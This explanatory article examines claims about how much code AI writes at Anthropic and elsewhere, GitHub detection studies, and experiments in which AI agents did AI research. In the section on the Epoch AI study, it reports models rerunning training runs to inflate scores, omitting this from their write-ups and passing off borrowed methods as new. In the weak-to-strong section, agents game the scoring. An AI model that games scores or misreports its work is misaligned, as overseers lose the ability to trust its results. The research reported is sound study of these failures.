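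The calculation is approximate because the filing gives the volume for July to September but Claude's share for September alone. If that share was lower in July and August, the remainder for the whole quarter could be larger than 4.5. The June figures have the same weakness, because the share is for May and the volume is for the quarter.

If the remainder is mostly auto-generated and uncredited code, people type far less than a tenth of Anthropic's code. An engineer who now types a fifth as much as in 2024 would account for 0.2 out of 45, or less than half a percent. The code share would then barely change even if what people do changed further. A rise from 92% to 95% could come entirely from counting auto-generated files differently.

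### How much more work gets done

The amount of code can rise forty-five times without the work done rising as much. Anthropic concedes that even the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding. But AI makes some code so easy to produce that people now write it for tasks they would once have skipped.

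Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which together made one class of errors in the company's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The improvement is real, but Claude saved four years of labor only if Anthropic would otherwise have paid someone to do the job, and the company lists it among work that would not have happened without Claude.

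In its October 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI lets them produce a lot of low-value code. A naive calculation would give a tenfold speed-up, since people would write only one line in ten. A reader objected in the comments that a gain below twofold would mean the quality of merged code had fallen a long way, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Anthropic's later account lends the objection some support, since many of its staff thought Claude's code had caught up with human code in quality by mid-2026. But good code can still add little if the task it serves doesn't matter much.

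Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the pace of the whole. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the same work takes 60% of the time. That is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6), even though AI writes 100% of the code. Amodei drew a similar conclusion about jobs in remarks quoted by Tech Newsday. When Claude writes 90% of the code, he said, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" because they can edit the code, write the hardest 10% or supervise the models.

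To measure output more directly, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then using internally. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, counting only projects they would have taken on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties, and it cites research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds the overall claim plausible.

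The fourfold figure had also appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had neither defined "productivity uplift" nor published the details of the survey, such as the wording of the question or how long people spent on it. A fourfold uplift could mean several things:

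- AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff. This is worth much less, because some work has to happen in sequence and extra people can't shorten it.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy.

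Redwood Research's guess, in the first sense, was about 1.55, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic's June wording, which was restricted to projects people would have worked on anyway, deals with much of the problem in the third sense. But it leaves "output" undefined, and a researcher could take that to mean experiments, findings or code.

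The difference between 1.55 and 4 has large consequences. Redwood Research uses a rough formula in which the pace of research depends on how fast people work and on how much computing power they have for experiments:

Pace of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole would go about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research's own guess is that staff work 1.55 times as fast, for which the same formula gives less than 1.2. The exponents are also guesses. Redwood Research considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 for staff somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold gain in staff speed makes AI progress 1.3 to 2.1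 times as fast.

Redwood Research wrote that it would expect full automation of coding and research much sooner if it came to believe in a true fourfold gain, so its doubts concern the survey more than the possibility of fast progress. It wanted a third party to interview staff who understood the different definitions, even if that made the sample less representative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since provided outside evidence on the pace of progress. AP (2026) summarised it as development going around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

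### What legal liability adds

A company is more accountable for a number in a registration statement than for one in an interview or on its website. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if the statement contained a false claim about an important fact when it took effect, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Several groups, each with its own lawyers, therefore have a reason to ask where the 90% comes from. In October 2025 Amodei could say "absolutely true" and freely narrow the claim a moment later, but narrowing a claim in a prospectus after investors have bought shares could be expensive.

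This partly meets Redwood Research's request for formal publication. Redwood had said that it already believed specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more safeguards against falsehood apply to them than to casual remarks. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a securities filing, so it is very unlikely that Anthropic invented the September figure outright.

But nobody in government has confirmed the figure. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed" and that the registration is not yet effective. It also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic printed the same warnings on the original filing a week earlier.

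Liability also discourages false statements more than vague ones. A company in the position of the table's middle row could truthfully report either 80% of all merged lines or 91% of the lines that Claude and people wrote. In the sentences that Europa Press quotes, Anthropic does not define a contribution or mention auto-generated code. A small error would also matter little in court, because investors would have to show that the fact was important to them, and few would have decided differently if the share had been 87%.

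The company had good reasons to prefer a high figure. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage at 9.0 and attributed that advantage to Claude Code, with annual recurring revenue of $2.5 billion. Anthropic advertises the product well by using it to write nearly all its own code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original filing as saying that the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors were already a likely audience for the 80% figure in June, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement.

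The duty to warn investors also gives Anthropic a reason to report a high figure. It published the September numbers alongside a discussion of the risk that AI could abruptly speed up AI development. It added that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened. A company that understates such a risk may later be sued, which rarely happens to one that overstates it. Anthropic could remove much of the remaining doubt by stating in the filing whether the 90% covers only merged lines and whether the total still includes auto-generated code.

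## Public GitHub code: an estimate made from outside the companies

Nobody outside Anthropic or Google can repeat the companies' counts, because their code is private. But millions of programmers publish code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software, so researchers can estimate AI's share of that code without relying on company announcements. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, January 2026) that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub at the end of 2024. Python is a widely used programming language, and a function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

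### Training a classifier on matched pairs

The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written functions from human-written ones, using examples whose authorship they knew. They took the human functions mostly from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and added some from later test collections because programming styles change. To create an AI-written counterpart for each human function, they used one language model to describe the function in English and a second to write a new function from that description. Because the two versions do much the same job, the classifier has to rely on how the code is written rather than what it does.

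On functions held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, which means it gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human function 96% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC doesn't show how many human functions the classifier wrongly flags, because that depends on where the researchers set the cut-off.

The team also tried the classifier on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. It still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code helped. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list the newer models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which are now well behind the best models.

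The researchers then applied the classifier to 5 million functions from about 31 million commits made between 2019 and 2024. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author and a date. The commits came from 100,097 programmers in the United States and from random samples of 2,000 programmers a year in each of five other countries. The researchers kept a function only if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines, so small repairs to existing functions didn't count (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

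### Correcting the share for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a share, as long as its users know how often it errs in each direction. The false-positive rate is the proportion of human functions that it flags as AI. The false-negative rate is the proportion of AI functions that it misses. Daniotti and colleagues estimated these rates from their labelled examples and used a correction equivalent to this one:

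Corrected share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 functions, and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. It flags 240 of the AI functions and 70 of the 700 human-written ones, so the observed share is 31%. The correction gives (31 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10 − 20) = 21 ÷ 70, or 30%, the true share.

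The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in this example, but they don't when AI writes very little of the code. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 functions, the classifier flags 40 of those and 95 human ones, so the observed share is 13.5%, almost three times the true 5%. The early years are therefore a useful check on the method. The corrected American share for 2020 was about zero, as it should be before the tools were in use.

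The correction produces a wrong estimate if the error rates in real code differ from those in the labelled examples. In the table, the analyst always assumes error rates of 10% and 20%.

| What has changed | True AI share | Actual false-positive rate | Actual false-negative rate | Observed share | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 10% | 20% | 31% | 30% |
| Newer models write code that the classifier often misses | 60% | 10% | 50% | 34% | 34% |
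| People's code has come to look more like AI's | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% | 40% |

In the second row, AI's share has doubled, but the estimate has barely changed. An outside observer could not detect this without new code samples whose authorship is known.

### Six countries at the end of 2024

Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement by the research institute that led the study, gives the final estimates by country:

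| Country | AI-written share of Python functions |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The American share had been about 5% in 2022. The result covers Python functions on GitHub, but the institute's headline applies it to "new software code" in general. The word "already" in the headline refers to a period that ended two years ago.

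China's 12% is the least certain of these figures. Many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a rival to GitHub, and those who publish on GitHub may not be typical. Daniotti and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China, which could explain a real gap between China and other countries in 2024. Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, expected Chinese models such as DeepSeek's to close that gap quickly.

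### 29% of the functions, 3.6% more commits

The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each American programmer's commits across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in the share of functions written by AI from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. If people had kept writing as many functions as before and AI had only added to them, the total number of functions would have risen by 41% (1 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.41). Unless commits also became much larger, most of the AI-written code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

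Experienced programmers accounted for the whole gain, with 6.2% more commits at the same level of use. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced users, but early-career programmers showed no statistically significant gain. So a group can write a larger share of its code with AI and benefit less from it.

These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the increase, since people may turn to AI in quarters when they have more code to write. As a partial check, Daniotti and colleagues examined data from before the tools arrived, when any apparent AI use must be a false positive, and found no statistically significant link with output. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the 3.6% estimate too low. The researchers calculate that experiments on how quickly people finish coding tasks imply gains of 6.0% to 15.7% at the same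 level of use, still far below 41%.

### Looking for signatures

The *Science* data end just before coding agents spread. Agents' commits can be counted in a different way because many agents label them, for example with a line in the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: dedicated accounts, phrases in commit messages, tags on authors' names, and the settings files that agents use. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data through autumn 2025. Searching only for its dedicated account would have found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%.

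Some tools leave almost no trace. In the census data for December 2024, 28,909 projects contained a settings file for the coding tool Cursor, but the researchers couldn't attribute any commits to it. Signatures are also optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code users can replace its signature with any text and Cursor users can turn theirs off.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether AI agents' commits can be recognised without a signature. They collected commits from 1,226 established projects, where five agents had signed about 6% of the commits made between June 2025 and August 2026. They then hid the signatures and trained several detectors to find the agents' commits. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, mainly because agents write long commit messages and make large changes. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with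 10 for a person's.

That detector would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of using an agent. In 1,000 commits, including 59 by agents, it would correctly flag about 29 and wrongly flag about 59 by people. Agents may have written some of the flagged commits attributed to people, because users can switch off the signature, so the detector could be more accurate than these figures suggest. But when the researchers compared only commits of similar size, its AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.600.

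A weak detector can still support an estimate of the overall share if its error rates stay the same, but they vary between coding agents. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the same method's AUC for Claude Code's commits was 0.524, close to random guessing. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) describes a similar decline as new models replace old ones. In Djire's tests, two specialised detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-written. The correction formula doesn't work for such a detector, because it divides by zero when the false-positive rate is 100% and the false-negative rate is zero. One of the two, GPTSniffer, uses an approach similar to the *Science* classifier's, although Daniotti and colleagues built theirs on a newer language model and trained it on their own examples.

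Editing makes detection even harder. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test with 2 million code samples from 77 models, found that detectors did particularly badly on code written partly by humans and partly by AI, and on code altered to fool them. An engineer who corrects an agent's draft produces mixed code, even without meaning to evade detection.

### What a rival government could learn

A government could use these methods to track how fast AI coding tools spread among a foreign country's programmers, and compare the pace with that at home. It could do this cheaply and without the programmers' cooperation, and a company's wish to impress investors wouldn't affect the result. The methods are much less useful for tracking a rival's AI research, because the leading laboratories keep their repositories private and choose what to release. China's 12% would have been practically the same whether DeepSeek's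 engineers wrote all of their internal code by hand or none of it.

The nearest public evidence is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The study covered open-source repositories for AI research and development from 224 organisations and found traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were by then reporting that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues call their 17% a floor. Public records can't show how much of the difference comes from AI use that left no trace and how much from a real gap between open projects and private laboratories.

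They did find that reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the rest. The share of code written by AI would not show this drop, which suggests that people were paying less attention to each line, whoever wrote it.

A laboratory could remove AI signatures from its code to look less automated, or add them to human work to look more automated. Inspectors who could see private repositories and agents' logs would rely less on these signatures.

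Even when nobody intends to deceive, checking a repository for traces of AI tools and checking its content can lead to different conclusions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) compared signs of coding agents in 197 repositories with a commercial detector's classification of each project's introductory document. The results matched in only 53.3% of cases. In 61 repositories, the document looked AI-written but the commit history showed no sign of an agent, perhaps because the programmers had copied text from a chatbot.

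### Why the percentages don't match

Other researchers count projects instead of code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found a rate more than twice as high in a newer sample, as well as strong signs of undetected use. A project counts if it has even one commit signed by an agent, so these percentages can be high even where agents write little of the code.

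Surveys can cover private code, but few of the programmers surveyed for a figure like Sonar's 42% keep a tally of how much of their code AI writes. Daniotti and colleagues also warn that people may under-report their use of AI at work to avoid being judged. Employees of companies that sell AI may have a motive to over-report it.

| Source | AI share | What the percentage refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
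| Daniotti and colleagues | 29% | New or mostly rewritten Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, end of 2024 |
| Sonar | 42% | Code that respondents believed AI had generated or significantly assisted, 2025 |
| Horikawa and colleagues | About 6% | Commits signed by five agents in established projects, June 2025 to August 2026 |
| Bodkin and colleagues | 17% | Pull requests with traceable AI use in open-source AI projects, second quarter of 2026 |
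| Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production, May 2026 |

Different measures of a single team's code could give results this far apart. Suppose the team merges 1,000 lines, 800 of them written by an agent. The agent's lines make up 10 long new functions and many small edits to old ones, while people write 20 short new functions. The agent makes 5 of the 20 commits and signs 3 of them. AI's share is then 80% by lines, 33% by new functions (10 of 30) and 15% by signed commits (3 of 20), even if the detector makes no mistakes.

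Daniotti and colleagues are nevertheless reassured that their 29% resembles the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. This is weak support, because the resemblance depends on which company figure they choose. For March 2025, Google's engineers had a figure of 28.7% if they counted pasted text and 70.6% if they didn't.

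## Research projects in which AI wrote all the code

Counting code does not show how far a research project would get if AI wrote every line. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave AI agents a research problem, computing power and a deadline, and left them to do the programming. AI wrote all or nearly all of the new code in each case, although the agents built on existing software, as people do. In some of these projects the agents fell far short of human researchers, and in others they did better.

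### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation to test agents on research that has no ready-made score. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

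They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the "personas", or characters, that language models take on, and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs), and web access.

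The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in three times: to repair a fault in the software that ran the agents, to grant the extra day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

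The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the agent had made them after seeing the results. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

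Both authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

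Each agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections, for example that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative result. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A programmer can see when code crashes and rerun it to check a fix, but a researcher whose data are criticized as unrepresentative has to decide whether to collect better data or give up the approach, and can't check that decision by rerunning code.

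The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also didn't let the agents finish without a paper, which may have encouraged the negative result. To check whether the model or its software was to blame, they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first agent had mostly relied on artificial changes to data. The new agent found a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small to support its conclusions.

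Two questions are also a very small sample. If agents could answer half of all such questions well enough to publish, they would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than the number of failures, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects and in the repeat.

### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a numerical score instead of reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method, a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to running one GPU for 125 days, and no internet access.

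The human comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Both had to improve on a strong existing method, the baseline, and Epoch AI expressed the result as a share of SDPO's improvement:

Share of the human gain = (new method's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

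If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, a method that scored 53.5 would achieve 35% of SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

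Both models overstated what they had done. They reran almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If such a method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed mechanisms as new.

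People therefore had to check every result, and AI's share of the code doesn't reflect that work. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence no longer supported them. There are too few runs to tell whether the difference came from the models, the instructions or having a score to raise.

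While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model by partly reconstructing SDPO. Its account of the method didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave the older Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the original result.

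Inventing a method is only part of the difficulty. These models had information about how SDPO worked and could write the code, but they couldn't get the same performance from it. A disappointing first run may be due to a bad idea, wrong settings or a bug, and Fable 5.1 probably stopped before finding out which. Chan and colleagues mention a related weakness in their paper on an intelligence explosion. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

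SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success. Most human attempts at a new training method probably achieve much less, and few lead to a paper. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. Epoch AI's result may therefore understate what Anthropic's staff can do with an unrestricted model.

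### Agents that beat researchers

Anthropic had published a far more favourable result in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. The teacher's answers are often wrong, and the strong model has to learn from them without copying the mistakes.

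The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

Gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap between them, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

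Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model costs. They proposed the ideas, wrote the programs, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents were also free to look for new methods, while the researchers were adjusting known ones. The agents' extra time was cheap, though, at $22 an hour.

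Some human decisions mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, explains that the researchers chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. They also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. A few sentences of human guidance therefore greatly improved the result without changing the share of code that AI wrote.

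The agents could submit any number of answers for scoring, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics version of the task, one agent found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding version, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests to get the answer. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had to anticipate or discover each trick. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the limit was extremely tight.

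The agents had developed their methods on data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and the methods only partly worked on other subjects. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse.

The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in the technical report Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. If they are right, the trial did not test the method that recovered 0.97. They also suspect that their way of extracting the strong model's judgements was too simple.

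A second project, from August 2026, offers better evidence that agents' methods can work beyond the original tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single GPU. It then tried to improve the model's scores on several public safety tests while largely preserving its general abilities.

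The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. But a model 4.7 times larger than a small one may still be far from a commercial product, and researchers with several weeks might have devised better methods.

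### Fixed goals and open questions

AI wrote all the code in all four studies, so the share of code it wrote can't explain why the results differed. The agents' goals and the standards for judging them varied much more.

| Study | Goal given to the agents | Standard of comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Expert judgement of a conference paper | Authors rejected both papers |
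| Owen and Bye | Invent a method that raises a test score | A published human method | 15% of the human gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | Recover as much of a performance gap as possible | A week of tuning by two researchers | 0.97 for the agents, 0.23 for the researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | Improve safety scores while largely preserving abilities | Methods from 28 researchers with up to eight hours | Agents' best methods did better |

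When a project has a fixed goal and an automatic score, agents can make up for a lack of judgement by trying a hundred ideas and keeping whichever scores highest. Anthropic regularly tests new models on a task of this kind, in which the model has to make a program that trains a small AI run faster while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

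Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a longer contest of the same sort, in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

Epoch AI's experiment shows that an automatic score doesn't guarantee success. Part of the reason is that a published breakthrough is harder to match than a week of tuning. The April project also had more room for improvement, because existing methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, and trial and error was faster because its models were small enough to train in under two hours.

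AI can also contribute more than programming. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the design of experiments separately from coding. One AI system acted as the researcher, while another, the same in every test, wrote the code. The researcher model received one of eight fixed problems, chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, measuring how much computing each needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 10 hours of computing to match an expert's 23 would have a multiplier of 2.3.

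The best model, Opus 5.5, achieved that multiplier at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the human level. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues tested. So on a fixed problem, the best models can now decide which experiment to run next and learn from it at least as efficiently as the experts in this test.

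Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of good research, but *TasteVal* doesn't measure it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent came up with its own questions and turned them into five finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a specialist workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers' ratings against human decisions. Humans still had some influence over the agent's research, because changing the one or two sentences that set its research area changed the kind of work it produced.

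Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is improving at smaller choices of direction. It found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn during real work with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic notes that it picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers in general.

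How much this matters for the speed of AI progress depends on how closely AI research resembles the scored tasks. Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be automated before most other work, partly because it has "many clear measures of success". A laboratory that mostly works on making training cheaper or raising test scores could hand over a lot of work to agents that could not write an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

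Laboratories can also make some open questions scorable by designing good tests. Wen and colleagues expect test design to become the main bottleneck in safety research, because agents will exploit any difference between what a test measures and what its designers wanted. People would then be left to decide what to measure and whether a high score means anything, which may involve very little code. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic has tried to measure that division of labour internally by rating who leads each piece of research work.

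## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: most code written by AI, different reported speed-ups

AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but their reported speed-ups differ widely. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. In November, an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

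Both findings compare a laboratory's recent pace with its own past pace, which shows whether progress has accelerated. The speed-up due to AI instead compares current progress with what it would be without AI. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so that without AI a laboratory would progress at only 70% of its old pace. If AI restores the old pace, progress hasn't accelerated, but it is 1.43 times as fast as it would be without AI (1 ÷ 0.7). A laboratory could also accelerate by buying more computers, with no help from AI.

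### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the risks of a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that some components of the research were becoming automated but people remained involved. "End-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model, which may take as long as before even if some steps go much faster.

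*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) also reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

That 88% is compatible with AI writing most of the code, because a person can steer a change without typing any of it. It also doesn't measure how much work people did. If an engineer used to spend ten hours on a change and now spends one hour instructing an agent and checking the result, the change still counts towards the 88%, even though the human labour has fallen by nine tenths.

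By the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited AI with both better models and faster launches, though he did not claim that the process ran without people.

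AI could be contributing a lot to Google DeepMind's gains without speeding them up, if it is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Faster launches are also weak evidence of faster progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but each offered a different balance of speed and depth, so they were partly variants of one advance. Progress may also have sped up after Google collected the data for its October report.

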